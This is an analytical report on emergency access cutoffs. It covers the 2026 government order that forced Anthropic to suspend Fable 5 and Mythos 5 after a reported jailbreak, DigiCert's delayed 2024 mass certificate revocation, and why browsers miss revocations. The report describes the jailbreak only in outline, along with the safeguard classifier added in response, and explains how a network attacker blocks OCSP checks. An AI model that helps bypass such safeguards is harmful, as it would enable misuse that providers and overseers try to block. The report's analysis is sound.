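The directive covered foreign nationals anywhere, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Americans could legally have kept using both models, but Anthropic explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the order took effect immediately and that the company had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time".

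The information a provider normally holds doesn't show a user's nationality. A network address gives only a rough location, so a Canadian engineer in Ohio looks the same as an American colleague at the next desk. A payment card shows only where the bank is.

A provider can target a cutoff only as precisely as it can identify its users. If it can tell accounts apart but not the people using them, it has to close every account that might include someone covered by the order. Suppose a provider has 1,000 business accounts with 50 users each, and 5% of all users, spread at random, are foreign nationals covered by the order. The chance that an account has none is 0.95^50, or about 8%. The provider would have to close all 1,000 accounts to block that 5% of users, or about 920 if it knew which accounts had no foreign nationals.

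The threatened penalties also gave Anthropic a reason to cut off access broadly. According to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), the letter threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for noncompliance. Anthropic risked prosecution if it left a foreign user with access, but only lost business and goodwill if it cut off an American. With hundreds of millions of users and a few hours to act, almost any company would have made the same choice.

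More notice would have allowed a narrower cutoff. With a month, Anthropic could have asked business customers to certify which employees were US citizens and issued separate credentials for those employees. This would still have taken a lot of work, and some customers would have made mistakes. A provider that wants to cut off access both quickly and selectively in an emergency has to collect the necessary information beforehand.

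A provider can get some of both by cutting off everyone first and then readmitting people as it verifies them. This suits a small restricted program better than a mass-market product. After the unauthorized use of Mythos Preview in April, for instance, Anthropic could have suspended access for the whole contractor and restored it to evaluators one by one, though this would have meant some lost working days.

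### Why Mythos Preview stayed on

Constantin reported on June 19 that some early testers, including Cisco and the industrial cybersecurity company Dragos, still had access to Mythos Preview, while the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had no access. Constantin attributed this difference to the export rule rather than merit.

Nationality alone doesn't explain this very well. Although Cisco is American, it has staff all over the world, so an order against use by any foreign national would have caused it the same trouble it caused Anthropic. The simpler explanation is that Mythos Preview was a different model. Anthropic disabled Mythos 5 and Fable 5 and said the order would not affect its other models.

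The passage of the letter quoted in News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) refers to "the Mythos or Fable models" without a version number, which leaves a little doubt about which models it covered. Reuters, which saw a copy, described the targets as the latest Mythos and Fable models, and those are the models Anthropic shut down.

ENISA did not yet have access when the shutdown came. Anthropic had offered the agency access after a meeting with the European Commission on May 29, but an ENISA official confirmed that it had no active access, according to Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model*. The EU still had to set up a secure way to use the model. The shutdown lengthened a delay that had already begun. Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay* reported that ENISA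 was testing Mythos 5 in September, by which time Anthropic had a newer version that ENISA did not get.

Some companies kept using Mythos Preview, an older model with similar capabilities, while the government treated its successor as a national security risk. That is hard to defend if the danger was the capability itself. It makes more sense if the government was concerned about the bypass of Fable's safeguards, since Fable was open to the public and Mythos Preview wasn't.

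### What customers lost

Fable was unavailable for about 18 days. Anthropic's other models kept working, so most customers could switch to Opus 4.8. Any software configured to use Fable failed until somebody changed it or a fallback rule switched it to another model.

Individual subscribers lost most of an introductory offer. Engadget's *Anthropic's Fable AI brings the capabilities of its unreleased Mythos model* reported at the launch that they could use Fable until June 22 without buying extra credits, but the shutdown ended their access after less than four days.

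The loss probably mattered more to security teams. Camille Stewart Gloster, a former deputy national cyber director, said in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) that companies had been using Mythos to find vulnerabilities and test their defenses before attackers could make full use of such models. More than a hundred technology and cybersecurity executives, including some from Google and Adobe, asked the government in a letter to lift the ban, which they said had "taken the best models away from defenders". Many of them worked for companies that wanted access, but their point about defenders is sound, because a total shutdown stops useful work as well as misuse.

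At least one Fable customer, Legion LegalTech, which has employees in Canada, sued to block the directive, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

### The government's case and Anthropic's objection

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote in the letter that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might get hold of the models. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, defended the decision before a House committee in July, saying it was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks. "It wasn't based on a phone call," he said (S&P Global, 2026). An administration official told Axios that other companies' models were not as dangerous as Mythos. Another person familiar with the government's thinking said the government would never have issued the order if Anthropic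 had fixed the problem or paused access instead of dismissing the problem.

Anthropic replied that the problem was minor. In Amazon's report, Fable had identified several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, written code showing how to exploit the flaw. When Anthropic tried the same tasks on other models, Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tested on the exploit could reproduce it, including its own small Haiku 4.5.

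This is a strong answer to that particular demonstration, because anyone with Amazon's report could repeat the comparison. If a model that anyone can use will do the same thing, turning off Fable protects nobody from that technique. Katie Moussouris, head of Luta Security, read the report at Anthropic's invitation and told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with it.

The comparison is less reassuring about what people might find next. Anthropic itself expects people to eventually discover "universal" jailbreaks, which unlock many forbidden abilities at once, and Fable has more to unlock than Haiku. Officials could reasonably want a public model like Fable withdrawn before that happens. But the government has not published its evaluation, so outsiders can't judge whether it had evidence of anything worse than Amazon's examples.

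Anthropic also objected to the procedure. The letter gave no details of the security concern, and the company had received only verbal evidence of the bypass. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but through a transparent process set out in law. It warned that withdrawing models over one narrow jailbreak would stop nearly all new releases if the same standard applied to everyone. This overstates the case a little, since officials said they had singled out this model for its abilities. But without written reasons, it was impossible to know where the threshold was.

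The order's legal basis was also doubtful. Mayer Brown notes that the Commerce Department had consistently said that remote use of cloud software was not an export, including in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that it did not already have that power. Anthropic complied with the order but disputed it while the models were off.

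### How access returned

Access returned in stages. On June 26, Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners from the license requirement for Mythos 5. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that more than 100 US companies and federal agencies could then use the model. The exemption covered foreign employees of both the partners and Anthropic. Because access now depended on a user's organization, Anthropic could enforce the restriction with an ordinary allow-list. It couldn't enforce the earlier restriction, which was based on nationality.

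The government lifted the controls on both models on June 30. Anthropic restored Fable worldwide in its own products and API on July 1 and promised to restore it on AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft's Foundry as quickly as possible. Subscribers could use up to half of their weekly limit on Fable through July 7, which Anthropic later extended to July 19, as Willison noted. Partners outside the approved US group still had to wait for Mythos 5.

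In exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks proactively, help develop standards for future models and report malicious activity to the government, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Anthropic also promised government testers earlier access to its most capable new models and said it was creating a team to monitor jailbreak reports around the clock.

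The technical fix was a new classifier, which Anthropic says blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. Fable sends blocked requests to Opus 4.8 and notifies the user. The classifier restricts far less than the shutdown did, and because it filters requests by their content, Anthropic doesn't need to know users' nationalities. But the company had to train and test the classifier first, while turning the model off took an evening. The new classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging than the old one did.

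## DigiCert's late revocation of 83,267 certificates, 2024

In July 2024, DigiCert, which issues website certificates, tried to give its customers a day's warning before revoking their certificates, and took almost five days to finish. Anthropic turned off Fable within five hours of the government's written order, but gave customers no time to prepare.

A web certificate is a signed file that links a site's name to a cryptographic key, so a browser can check that it has reached the real site. The companies that issue certificates, known as certificate authorities, must first check that the applicant controls the domain name. If an authority issues a certificate for a bank's domain to someone else, that person may be able to impersonate the bank.

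The CA/Browser Forum, a voluntary group of certificate authorities and software makers, sets the rules for issuing and revoking certificates. According to the Forum's *Latest Baseline Requirements*, the rules are mandatory only if software makers adopt and enforce them. Browser makers enforce them by keeping lists of the authorities they trust, and an authority removed from those lists loses most of its business.

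A certificate authority must revoke a certificate within 24 hours if it obtains evidence that its check of who controls the domain "should not be relied upon" (quoted in DigiCert, 2024). It has five days for many lesser faults. Neither limit has an exception for customers who aren't ready.

### The missing underscore

DigiCert let customers prove that they controlled a domain by adding a random string to the domain's DNS records, the public directory that computers use to look up names. If a customer used the string as the name of a new subdomain, the string had to begin with an underscore, as in _x7k2.example.com (real strings are much longer). One path through DigiCert's software neither added the underscore nor checked for it.

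The underscore matters because some services let the public create subdomains. Suppose such a service owns example.com and lets anyone register a name under it unless the name begins with an underscore. If DigiCert's random string didn't have to begin with an underscore, a stranger could register the string as a subdomain, pass the check and get a certificate for example.com itself.

DigiCert told customers that the underscore prevented an accidental clash with a real name, which was extremely unlikely anyway. A commenter on its incident report correctly replied that this missed the danger, since an attacker would create the name on purpose. A DNS specialist at DigiCert then looked for services where the attack could have worked and found one, No-IP, whose paying users could create long enough names. After talking to No-IP's executives, the specialist concluded that nobody had obtained a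 certificate this way.

In the incident report *DigiCert*, the company's head of compliance, Jeremy Rowley, traced the flaw to a software overhaul that began in August 2019. The flaw affected 83,267 certificates belonging to 6,807 customers. Engineers unknowingly removed it in June 2024 while simplifying the software. A researcher who noticed the change wrote to DigiCert on July 3. Support staff repeatedly asked for the serial number of an affected certificate, which the researcher didn't provide. DigiCert began reviewing its code 24 days after the first message, on July 27, and found the cause in less than a day.

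Rowley accepted blame for not involving the engineers sooner, and resigned. Several people in the discussion objected that announcing a resignation in an incident report may teach others to hide their mistakes.

### From notice to revocation

Rowley also filed a separate report on the delay, *DigiCert* (2024). Together the two reports give most of these times:

| Time (UTC) | Event | Time since notice |
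|---|---|---|
| July 29, 02:17 | DigiCert reports the flaw publicly and says it expects no delay | 20 h 19 min before |
| July 29, 22:36 | DigiCert identifies the certificates and gives customers 24 hours' notice | 0 |
| July 30, 11:33 | DigiCert learns that a customer is asking a court to block revocation | 12 h 57 min |
| July 30, 19:01 | The court grants the order | 20 h 25 min |
| July 30, 19:52 | DigiCert decides to delay revocation, up to a total of 120 hours | 21 h 16 min |
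| July 31, 21:48 | DigiCert stops accepting requests for a delay | 47 h 12 min |
| August 1 | DigiCert gives up sorting the requests and delays for everyone who isn't ready | 2 to 3 days |
| August 3, 19:30 | DigiCert revokes the last of the web certificates | 116 h 54 min |

DigiCert elsewhere gives 20:47 as the time it finished. In a status notice, DigiCert (2024) warned that the published lists of revoked certificates could take up to four more hours to update.

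The start of the 24 hours is open to dispute. DigiCert counted from 22:36 on July 29, when it had the serial numbers, but it had known the cause since 03:56 on July 28. If the clock started then, the deadline passed more than 18 hours before DigiCert warned any customers, and the whole process took about 160 hours. One commenter noted that DigiCert's method also creates a bad incentive, because an authority that compiles its list slowly gets more time.

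Compiling the list took so long partly because only one team could query the certificate database, and that team wasn't readily available. DigiCert has since trained other staff to do it and set a target of six hours, day or night. It tests them with unannounced exercises, and they met the target in the first.

### A court order for 72 certificates

Alegeus Technologies, the customer that went to court, has payment software that handles health-benefit accounts. It asked a federal court in Utah for a temporary restraining order, which a judge can grant after hearing only one side. The judge granted it about an hour after Alegeus filed its motion, before DigiCert could respond. The order barred DigiCert from revoking Alegeus's certificates for seven days or until a hearing, whichever came first.

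In its filing, quoted in *Health Industry Company Sues to Prevent Certificate Revocation* (2024), Alegeus said it had to coordinate the change with hundreds of clients and had generally promised them much more than 24 hours' notice. It also argued that people would have trouble reaching their healthcare accounts, and that DigiCert had broken its contract with Alegeus by supplying improperly validated certificates. The CA/Browser Forum meeting slides *Dealing with Temporary Restraining Orders* (2025) point out that the court didn't have all the contract documents.

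The missing documents mattered because the main agreement, which Alegeus did submit, described itself as the entire agreement and had no relevant clause on revocation. DigiCert said the agreement incorporated separate terms of use, which let DigiCert revoke without notice. DigiCert may well be right, but a judge with an hour to decide is more likely to read a clause in the main agreement than to look for one in another document.

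The court order covered only 72 certificates, so it can't explain why the other 83,195 were revoked late. DigiCert attributed the wider delay to customers who ran critical infrastructure, and said it had decided to delay after consulting browser makers. Google's Chrome team replied that it had no authority to grant exceptions and had left the decision to DigiCert. On August 2, DigiCert and Alegeus jointly asked the court to lift the order, and it did so the next day.

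### Why DigiCert delayed everyone

DigiCert could revoke all of the certificates in about an hour and a half, and its systems were ready to start before the 24 hours ran out. It spent nearly all of the 117 hours waiting for customers and deciding what to do about those who weren't ready.

Many customers learned of the deadline late or not at all. DigiCert sent emails, telephoned, updated its status page and put a notice in its customer portal, which only people who logged in would see. Some customers understandably took the email for phishing, since it told them to log in and replace their security credentials within a day. Others said they had never received it and had heard the news on Reddit.

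Most affected customers also replaced certificates by hand. They had to request each new certificate, sometimes prove control of the domain again, and install the certificate wherever the old one was in use. Even some customers with automatic replacement missed the deadline, because their process included a manual approval or their software couldn't detect that a certificate needed replacing early. A standard called ARI lets software check this with the certificate authority, but DigiCert didn't support it at the time. It has since added support.

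DigiCert then made the problem worse by changing its policy 17 minutes before the 24 hours ended. It had refused every request for a delay, so it had kept no record of which customers had a real emergency. At 22:19 on July 30, it invited customers with "exceptional circumstances" to apply for a delay by email. Around 500 requests arrived, and most of the customers said only that they didn't have enough time.

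If checking one request took half an hour, checking 500 would take ten reviewers 25 hours without a break. DigiCert's staff also had to help customers install new certificates during this period. By August 1 the staff were overwhelmed by the requests, and DigiCert gave every customer until August 3 except those who had confirmed that they were finished.

On July 30, DigiCert announced that it would revoke the certificates of any customer who hadn't written by 19:30 the next day. If it had kept to this default, most of the 6,807 customers would have had their certificates revoked three days earlier than under the final plan. But some of the customers who hadn't written hadn't seen the notice, and they might have included a hospital.

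DigiCert concluded that it should never offer to delay a revocation, because any hint of a possible delay brings a flood of requests. It rejected a suggestion to create a standard request form for the same reason. However, DigiCert had started with a flat refusal in July and abandoned it within a day. Finding out beforehand which customers run critical systems, and making them prove that they can replace a certificate quickly, seems more likely to work than a flat refusal, though it is harder to administer.

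### Revoking before notifying

One commenter on the Rowley report about the delay wrote that if DigiCert had revoked everything immediately and notified customers afterwards, "this whole affair would have been avoided". DigiCert's terms allowed this. Revoking the whole batch would have taken 90 minutes, so DigiCert could have finished by shortly after midnight on July 30, hours before the judge ruled on Alegeus's request.

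DigiCert replied that customers in telecommunications, cloud services and healthcare could not replace their certificates in time "without critical service interruptions". The Chrome team agreed that customers faced real difficulties, with major implications for critical infrastructure. But DigiCert never published a list of the services at risk, and it said it had revoked all the certificates before it finished analyzing the requests, so outsiders can't tell how many of the emergencies were real.

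Revoking without warning is clearly right when a thief holds the credential, because every hour of warning helps the thief. Here, nobody had found a certificate held by the wrong party, and the flaw had existed for years, so four more days probably added little risk. Revoking at midnight would have broken the websites of thousands of companies that had done nothing wrong. A reader of the blog post on the lawsuit similarly argued that Alegeus, by suing to keep its certificates, had shown that it had authorized them, which removed most of the danger the rule guards against.

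The critics have a better argument about the long run, because customers who expect a delay whenever they ask for one have little reason to automate, and the next emergency may involve real thieves. But in *Lawyers, (no) Guns, and Money and the CA system*, a post on a Mozilla mailing list, Ladd (2024) questioned whether widespread revocation within 24 hours was realistic at all.

A member of the Chrome team suggested that certificate authorities could have fewer such emergencies by checking each domain with two or three independent methods before issuing a certificate. A flaw in one method then wouldn't make the certificate unreliable. DigiCert liked the idea and put it on its engineers' list.

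### Entrust and the new rules

Browser makers can punish late revocation severely. About a month before DigiCert's incident, Google announced that Chrome would stop trusting Entrust, another certificate authority, citing "a pattern of compliance failures" and broken promises to improve. Many of those failures were late revocations. Chrome continued to trust DigiCert, and its team said that this delay alone was not a reason for enforcement. The threat seems to deter repeated failures, but an authority can reasonably expect to remain trusted after one late mass revocation if it reports the delay and promises to improve.

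Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, tightened its policy in March 2025. Mozilla's *Enhancing CA Practices* describes delayed revocation as a major focus of the new version. The policy set clearer expectations and required all authorities that issue web certificates to have a plan for mass revocation by September 1, 2025.

The CA/Browser Forum then added a similar requirement to its own rules. Of the 30 certificate issuers that took part in the vote on *Ballot SC-089* (2025), 29 voted in favor and Entrust abstained. Since December 1, 2025, each authority has had to declare publicly that it maintains such a plan, tests it every year and learns from the tests.

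A plan has to cover much of what DigiCert improvised. Mozilla's *CA/Mass Revocation Events* lists the required parts, including:

- the conditions that trigger the plan (the sample text suggests 100 certificates, or 1% of the authority's total)
- up-to-date contact details for customers, and ways to reach them
- a division of the work into automatic and manual tasks
- a time target for each phase
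- named people for each role

An independent assessor also has to review the plan.

The tests may be too gentle. The draft put up for discussion in *MRSP 3.0* (Wilson, 2024) included an annual test in which the authority would revoke 30 randomly chosen certificates within five days. The Chrome team opposed such "fire drills", and Mozilla's guidance now accepts simulations and tabletop exercises, in which staff talk through an imagined incident. A tabletop exercise could have shown DigiCert that only one team knew how to query the database, but probably not that customers would mistake the warning for phishing, because customers receive no emails during such an exercise.

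SSL.com, another certificate authority, carried out a mass revocation on April 3, 2026, after a fault in a supplier's software affected how it checked domains, according to its *Compliance Update* (2026). The company described the fault as a policy matter, not a security issue.

The Forum is also trying to settle when revocation deadlines start and what counts as revocation. *Draft Ballot SC-XX*, written by the Chrome team and presented by Katerbarg (2025), gives an authority 24 hours to decide whether a problem report contains enough detail to act on, including at least one affected certificate. The existing deadlines start after that. The draft also defines revocation as publishing the certificate's new status, so marking it as revoked in an internal database wouldn't count. The Forum was still discussing the ballot in late 2026.

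At an October 2025 meeting, a representative of the certificate authority HARICA proposed allowing up to 90 days to revoke a certificate that meets the common rules but breaks its issuer's own stricter policy. The 90-day figure was a placeholder, and the example given was a certificate valid for one second too long. CA/Browser Forum's *Minutes of the F2F 66 Meeting in Warsaw, Poland* (2025) records the browser makers' objections, including that nobody had shown how a longer period would make users safer. It is also hard to see how a five-day deadline makes users safer in the one-second example.

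### Proposals on court orders

The Forum has discussed restraining orders but doesn't appear to have adopted any rule or guidance on them. The 2025 slides propose that the industry prepare a standard response, that certificate authorities be required to contest such orders, and that contracts make the right to revoke clearer. They also suggest publishing the names of customers who go to court.

Palmer (2025), in *Mitigations needed for legal action imposing delayed revocation*, suggested two harsher measures. Browser makers could make the deadline too short for any customer to reach a judge in time, or they could automatically stop trusting any authority that revokes late, whatever the reason. Under the second measure, an authority could tell the judge that an order might destroy its business, but if the judge granted the order anyway, the authority would have to choose between contempt of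 court and ruin. Another participant called it unethical to put people in that position. This objection seems decisive, because a customer's lawsuit shouldn't be able to put an authority out of business just for obeying a court.

A shorter deadline would work against lawsuits, but it would give honest customers less time, and many of them couldn't manage with 24 hours.

### How an AI provider's position differs

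An AI provider could face DigiCert's problem if it had to replace the keys of thousands of honest customers at once, for instance after a breach of its own systems. It too would depend on people to read an urgent email and install new credentials, often by hand. It would need an accurate list of affected keys much sooner than 20 hours after discovery, and it should already know which customers can't tolerate an outage and whom to call at each one.

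Cutting off someone who is misusing a restricted model is simpler, because the provider doesn't owe them a warning. The Forum's draft ballot loosens the language on notifying customers for a similar reason. Members noted at the Warsaw meeting that a warning can tip off a customer who is abusing a certificate, which is a bigger problem when the police are involved.

An AI provider can also reverse a mistaken suspension more easily, because it can restore access without any work by the customer. The Forum's rules don't let an authority reinstate a revoked web certificate, so the customer has to get a new one and install it. An AI provider therefore risks much less harm by suspending an account before investigating, though the customer's service may still fail in the meantime. The provider also refuses requests on servers that it or its cloud partner runs, whereas DigiCert could only publish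 a list of revoked certificates and rely on browsers to check it.

Customers of AI providers can go to court too, and a business that depends on a model could plausibly show the kind of immediate harm that Alegeus claimed. Once a provider has cut off access, it is too late for a court to forbid the cutoff, but a judge could still order the provider to restore the account, and the provider couldn't claim that this was technically difficult. Providers would be wise to state in the main contract that they can suspend access without notice.

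AI providers also face less outside pressure to explain themselves. Browser makers' rules required DigiCert to account for its delay in public. It spent ten months answering questions from competitors and members of the public, so outsiders know to the minute when it decided to delay. Anthropic has faced no comparable public questioning over Mythos Preview and has never said when the unauthorized users lost access.

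## Revoked certificates that browsers still accept

Revoking a certificate protects nobody until visitors' browsers refuse it, though DigiCert considered its work finished when it had revoked the last one. In April 2026 the network researcher Geoff Huston got a certificate for a test website, revoked it a few hours later and confirmed that it appeared on the authority's public list of revoked certificates. After 48 hours, Firefox, Chrome and Safari all still accepted it, according to APNIC's *Revocation of X.509 certificates* (2026), a post on the blog of the Asia-Pacific internet registry.

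The propagation delay includes the time during which browsers still accept a revoked certificate. If a browser never receives notice of the revocation, the delay lasts until the certificate expires.

### How a browser can find out

When a browser connects to a website, the site sends its certificate. Revoking a certificate doesn't change the certificate itself, so the browser has to learn about the revocation from another source.

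The oldest source is a certificate revocation list (CRL), in which the authority publishes the serial numbers of the certificates it has revoked. The browser downloads the list from an address in the certificate, checks the authority's signature and the dates, and looks for the certificate's serial number. It can reuse its copy until the list expires. Huston's list was valid for nine days, so a browser that downloaded it just before a revocation could miss the change for that long. The browser also had to download more than 1,500 entries to check one certificate.

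The Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP) replaces the download with a query. The browser sends the serial number to the authority's server, which returns a signed answer of "good", "revoked" or "unknown". Browsers can store these answers too, for seven days in one of Huston's examples. Each query also delays the connection, by a median of 100 milliseconds in Firefox according to Mozilla's *CRLite*, and reveals to the authority which site the user is visiting.

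With stapling, the website fetches the authority's signed answer in advance and sends it along with its certificate. Visitors don't have to wait, and the authority doesn't learn who they are. But even after the certificate is revoked, a thief who impersonates the site with a stolen key can leave the answer out, or attach an old "good" one until it expires.

Browser makers can also collect the authorities' lists, condense them and send the result to every installed browser, which then checks certificates against its own copy without contacting anyone. Chrome's version, CRLSets, includes only some revocations, and Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, describes it mainly as a way to block certificates in emergencies. Firefox's version, CRLite, covers far more and updates every 12 hours. The main weakness of both is that the browser accepts any revoked certificate missing from its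 copy.

### Why browsers fail open

If an OCSP query gets no answer, the browser can refuse the connection, but browsers have usually gone ahead as though the certificate were good.

Browsers had a practical reason to accept certificates when they couldn't check whether they had been revoked. Chung (2019), in *Is the web ready for OCSP Must-Staple?*, reported that 36.8% of OCSP servers had at least one outage, typically lasting a few hours. Chung's team had sent 14,634 queries an hour to 536 servers, starting in April 2018, according to APNIC's *Incorporating OCSP Must-Staple into certificates* (2019). If a browser had failed closed, rejecting any certificate it couldn't check, these outages would have blocked its users from working websites, and it would have seemed broken next to a competitor that still loaded them.

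Browser makers also argued that if browsers failed closed, an attacker could take down many websites by overloading one OCSP server. Liu, Tome and colleagues (2015), in *An End-to-End Measurement of Certificate Revocation in the Web's PKI*, replied that certificate authorities could distribute copies of their answers across many servers. They also thought that visible failures might push customers to demand better service from unreliable authorities. The technical point is fair, but websites and their visitors would have suffered those failures before the service improved.

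Failing open would be less dangerous if failures were random. But to misuse a stolen website key, a thief has to direct visitors' traffic to a fake site, and this often means controlling part of the network. The same control lets the thief make the check fail:

1. A thief who runs a café's Wi-Fi has a bank's stolen key and its revoked certificate.
2. A customer enters the bank's address, and the thief's computer responds with the certificate.
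3. The browser sends an OCSP query to the authority. The query isn't encrypted, so the thief can recognize it and block it.
4. The browser gets no answer and loads the fake page.

The check therefore fails during the attack, although it works at other times. Adam Langley, a Google engineer quoted by APNIC, called online checking "useless" for this reason. That slightly overstates the problem, because a thief who diverts traffic close to the website, without controlling the visitor's connection, may be unable to block the query. The check is still a poor defense against the person in the café.

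An extension called Must-Staple aimed to fix this by marking a certificate so that browsers refuse it unless the website attaches a valid answer. A thief then gains nothing by leaving the answer out. *Is the Web Ready for OCSP Must-Staple?*, the full study by Chung, Lok and colleagues behind Chung's post, found that only 0.02% of certificates had the mark and that Firefox was the only major browser to honor it. The popular web-server programs Apache and Nginx didn't handle stapling correctly, so a site that used Must-Staple risked turning away visitors.

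### Replacing without revoking after Heartbleed

Even a perfect browser can reject only certificates that have been revoked, and many owners never ask for revocation. The best evidence comes from Heartbleed, a flaw in the widely used encryption software OpenSSL that became public on April 7, 2014. Anyone could send an affected server a malformed message and get back up to 64 kilobytes of its memory, which might include the private key for its certificate. OpenSSL didn't log these messages, so owners couldn't tell whether someone had taken their key. They needed to fix the software, get a new certificate with a new key and revoke the old one.

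Zhang, Choffnes and colleagues, in *Analysis of SSL Certificate Reissues and Revocations in the Wake of Heartbleed*, treated Heartbleed as a natural experiment because all the affected certificate owners had reason to act from the same day. They picked out certificates belonging to the million most popular websites from roughly weekly scans of the internet. About three weeks after the announcement, they connected to the servers and used the features each one supported to infer whether it had ever run the flawed software. This method identified 98% of the servers that another team had found vulnerable on April 9.

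They found 107,712 certificates whose keys the flaw might have exposed. By the end of April, owners had replaced 26.7% of these certificates and revoked less than 13%. The researchers also fitted a curve to the share not yet revoked after *x* days:

share not revoked = 0.830 + 0.179e^(−0.073*x*)

By this formula, owners had revoked about 6% after one week and 13% after three, and would never revoke more than 17%. Three weeks of data can't show what happened much later, but the initial rush was clearly ending, because by April 28 the number of domains revoking certificates each day had fallen most of the way back to its earlier level.

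Owners who replaced their certificates because of Heartbleed must have known about the problem, yet they left 60% of the old certificates unrevoked. A new certificate doesn't stop a thief from using the old one, just as removing LiteLLM's master key from GitHub didn't stop the key from working. In about 4% of these replacements, the owner reused the possibly stolen key, so the new certificate was no safer than the old one.

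People seem to have caused most of the delay. Authorities had updated 95% of their revocation lists within the previous 24 hours, so the lists weren't the cause. Revocations also fell every weekend, including the first one after the announcement. In an informal survey of seven administrators, some thought revocation was unimportant because they had fixed the software quickly, even though the flaw had existed for two years by then.

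Some of those owners may have judged the risk correctly. An exposed key isn't necessarily stolen, and a separate study of old network recordings found no evidence that anyone had exploited Heartbleed before it was announced on April 7. After that the flaw was public, yet three weeks later about a tenth of the affected certificates were still on unpatched servers.

### What browsers checked in 2015

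Liu and colleagues traced certificate revocations through to the browser, using 74 internet scans from October 2013 to March 2015 and 2,800 revocation lists that they downloaded every day for six months. Certificate authorities had revoked more than 8% of unexpired certificates, mostly because of Heartbleed, up from just over 1% before it.

To test browsers, the researchers created their own certificate authority and set the browsers to trust it. They built 244 test cases that varied the number of certificates in the chain, the method of checking for revocation and the kind of failure. They tested 30 combinations of browser and operating system.

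No browser passed every test in its default settings. Internet Explorer did best, and its latest version was the only one to refuse a connection when it couldn't check the website's own certificate. Firefox ignored certificate revocation lists (CRLs). Chrome made most of its checks only for "extended validation" certificates, for which authorities examine the applicant's identity more thoroughly. No mobile browser checked whether certificates had been revoked. Android's browsers requested stapled answers, which are revocation statuses that the website sends with its certificate, but ignored them even when the status was "revoked".

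Chrome's CRLSets were fast but covered very little. Of the revocations they included, 60% appeared within a day and more than 90% within two days. But CRLSets included only 0.35% of the 11.5 million revocations in the authorities' lists. Even for the 1,000 most popular websites, they included 41 of 392 revocations.

According to the researchers, website administrators argued that they didn't need to revoke certificates because browsers rarely checked for revocation, while browser makers saw no need to check because administrators rarely revoked. Both had a point, so neither had much reason to change first.

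### The return to lists

These studies are more than a decade old, and the methods they measured have changed much since then. OCSP in particular is being phased out. The CA/Browser Forum made it optional for certificate authorities in August 2023, according to Let's Encrypt's *Intent to End OCSP Service*. Let's Encrypt, a nonprofit that issues more certificates than any other authority, was handling about 340 billion OCSP queries a month at the start of 2025. It scheduled its OCSP servers to shut down on August 6 of that year. Aas (2024), in *Ending OCSP Support in 2025*, gave privacy as the main reason, because a government could force an authority to record who visits which site. The service also used a lot of resources. Let's Encrypt dropped Must-Staple at the same time because few browsers had ever supported it.

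Revocation lists have become important again, but browser makers now do most of the downloading. Mozilla turned on CRLite for all desktop users in Firefox 137, on April 1, 2025, according to Feisty Duck's *Mozilla fixes certificate revocation checking*. The certificate authorities' lists total about 300 megabytes, and CRLite conveys the same information in about 300 kilobytes a day. That is half the size of Chrome's CRLSets, which Mozilla says include only about 1% of the four million revocations.

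CRLite saves this space with two layers of filters. The first is compact and flags every revoked certificate, but it also flags some valid ones. Suppose there are a billion certificates, four million of them revoked, and the filter wrongly flags one valid certificate in 250. It flags about eight million certificates, half of them valid, and the second filter only has to separate the valid ones from the revoked ones. Mozilla can find the wrongly flagged certificates in advance because public logs list the certificates that authorities issue.

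Chrome's smaller list would be adequate if Google could tell which revocations matter for security. Mozilla argues that nobody can do this reliably, because about half of all revocations come without a reason and the stated reasons are often ambiguous. The Heartbleed study supports this view. Only 1.18% of the revocations it linked to Heartbleed listed a compromised key as the reason, although that was why owners needed to revoke their certificates.

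CRLite should have caught Huston's certificate, and APNIC doesn't explain why Firefox 148 accepted it. The certificate was only two days old, so Mozilla may not yet have added it to the data it uses to build the filters. A user had earlier reported, in a comment on Mozilla's bug tracker, that Firefox was accepting revoked Let's Encrypt certificates after Let's Encrypt dropped OCSP. Neither report shows how often CRLite fails, but both are reasons to test it independently.

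### Letting certificates expire

Many in the industry have concluded that they can't rely on revocation and should make certificates expire sooner. A browser checks expiry by comparing the date in the certificate with its own clock. It needs no message from the network to do this, so a thief on a café's Wi-Fi can't block the check. Expiry also works when the owner never notices the theft or never asks for revocation.

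In April 2025, the CA/Browser Forum voted to cut the maximum lifetime of certificates in stages. Twenty-five certificate issuers and all four browser makers voted in favor, and five issuers abstained. The Forum's *Ballot SC081v3* (2025) calls lifetimes "incredibly reliable" compared with services that report revocations. It also notes that issuers don't always revoke on time even when they know exactly which certificates are affected, as happened at DigiCert.

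The schedule below comes from DigiCert. The last column assumes owners use each certificate for its full lifetime, though in practice they need to replace it somewhat earlier.

| Date of issue | Maximum lifetime | Certificates needed per year |
|---|---|---|
| Before March 15, 2026 | 398 days | 1 |
| From March 15, 2026 | 200 days | 2 |
| From March 15, 2027 | 100 days | 4 |
| From March 15, 2029 | 47 days | 8 |

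Since January 2026, any Let's Encrypt customer has been able to choose much shorter-lived certificates, which last 160 hours, or just over six days, according to McPherrin (2026), in *6-day and IP Address Certificates are Generally Available*. These are optional, and as of July 2026 most Let's Encrypt certificates still lasted 90 days, though it planned to reduce its maximum to 45 days by February 2028, according to its *Certificate Lifetime Rationale and Plans*.

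Huston doubts that a 45-day certificate lifetime is much better than a 90-day one, since attackers now need only minutes or hours. That is right for attackers who are ready to act, and even six days would be too long to stop them. But short lifetimes help with the thousands of old credentials that owners forget. With a 47-day limit, every certificate exposed by Heartbleed would have expired by May 24, 2014. Without that limit, some certificates that owners replaced but didn't revoke could have stayed valid until 2020.

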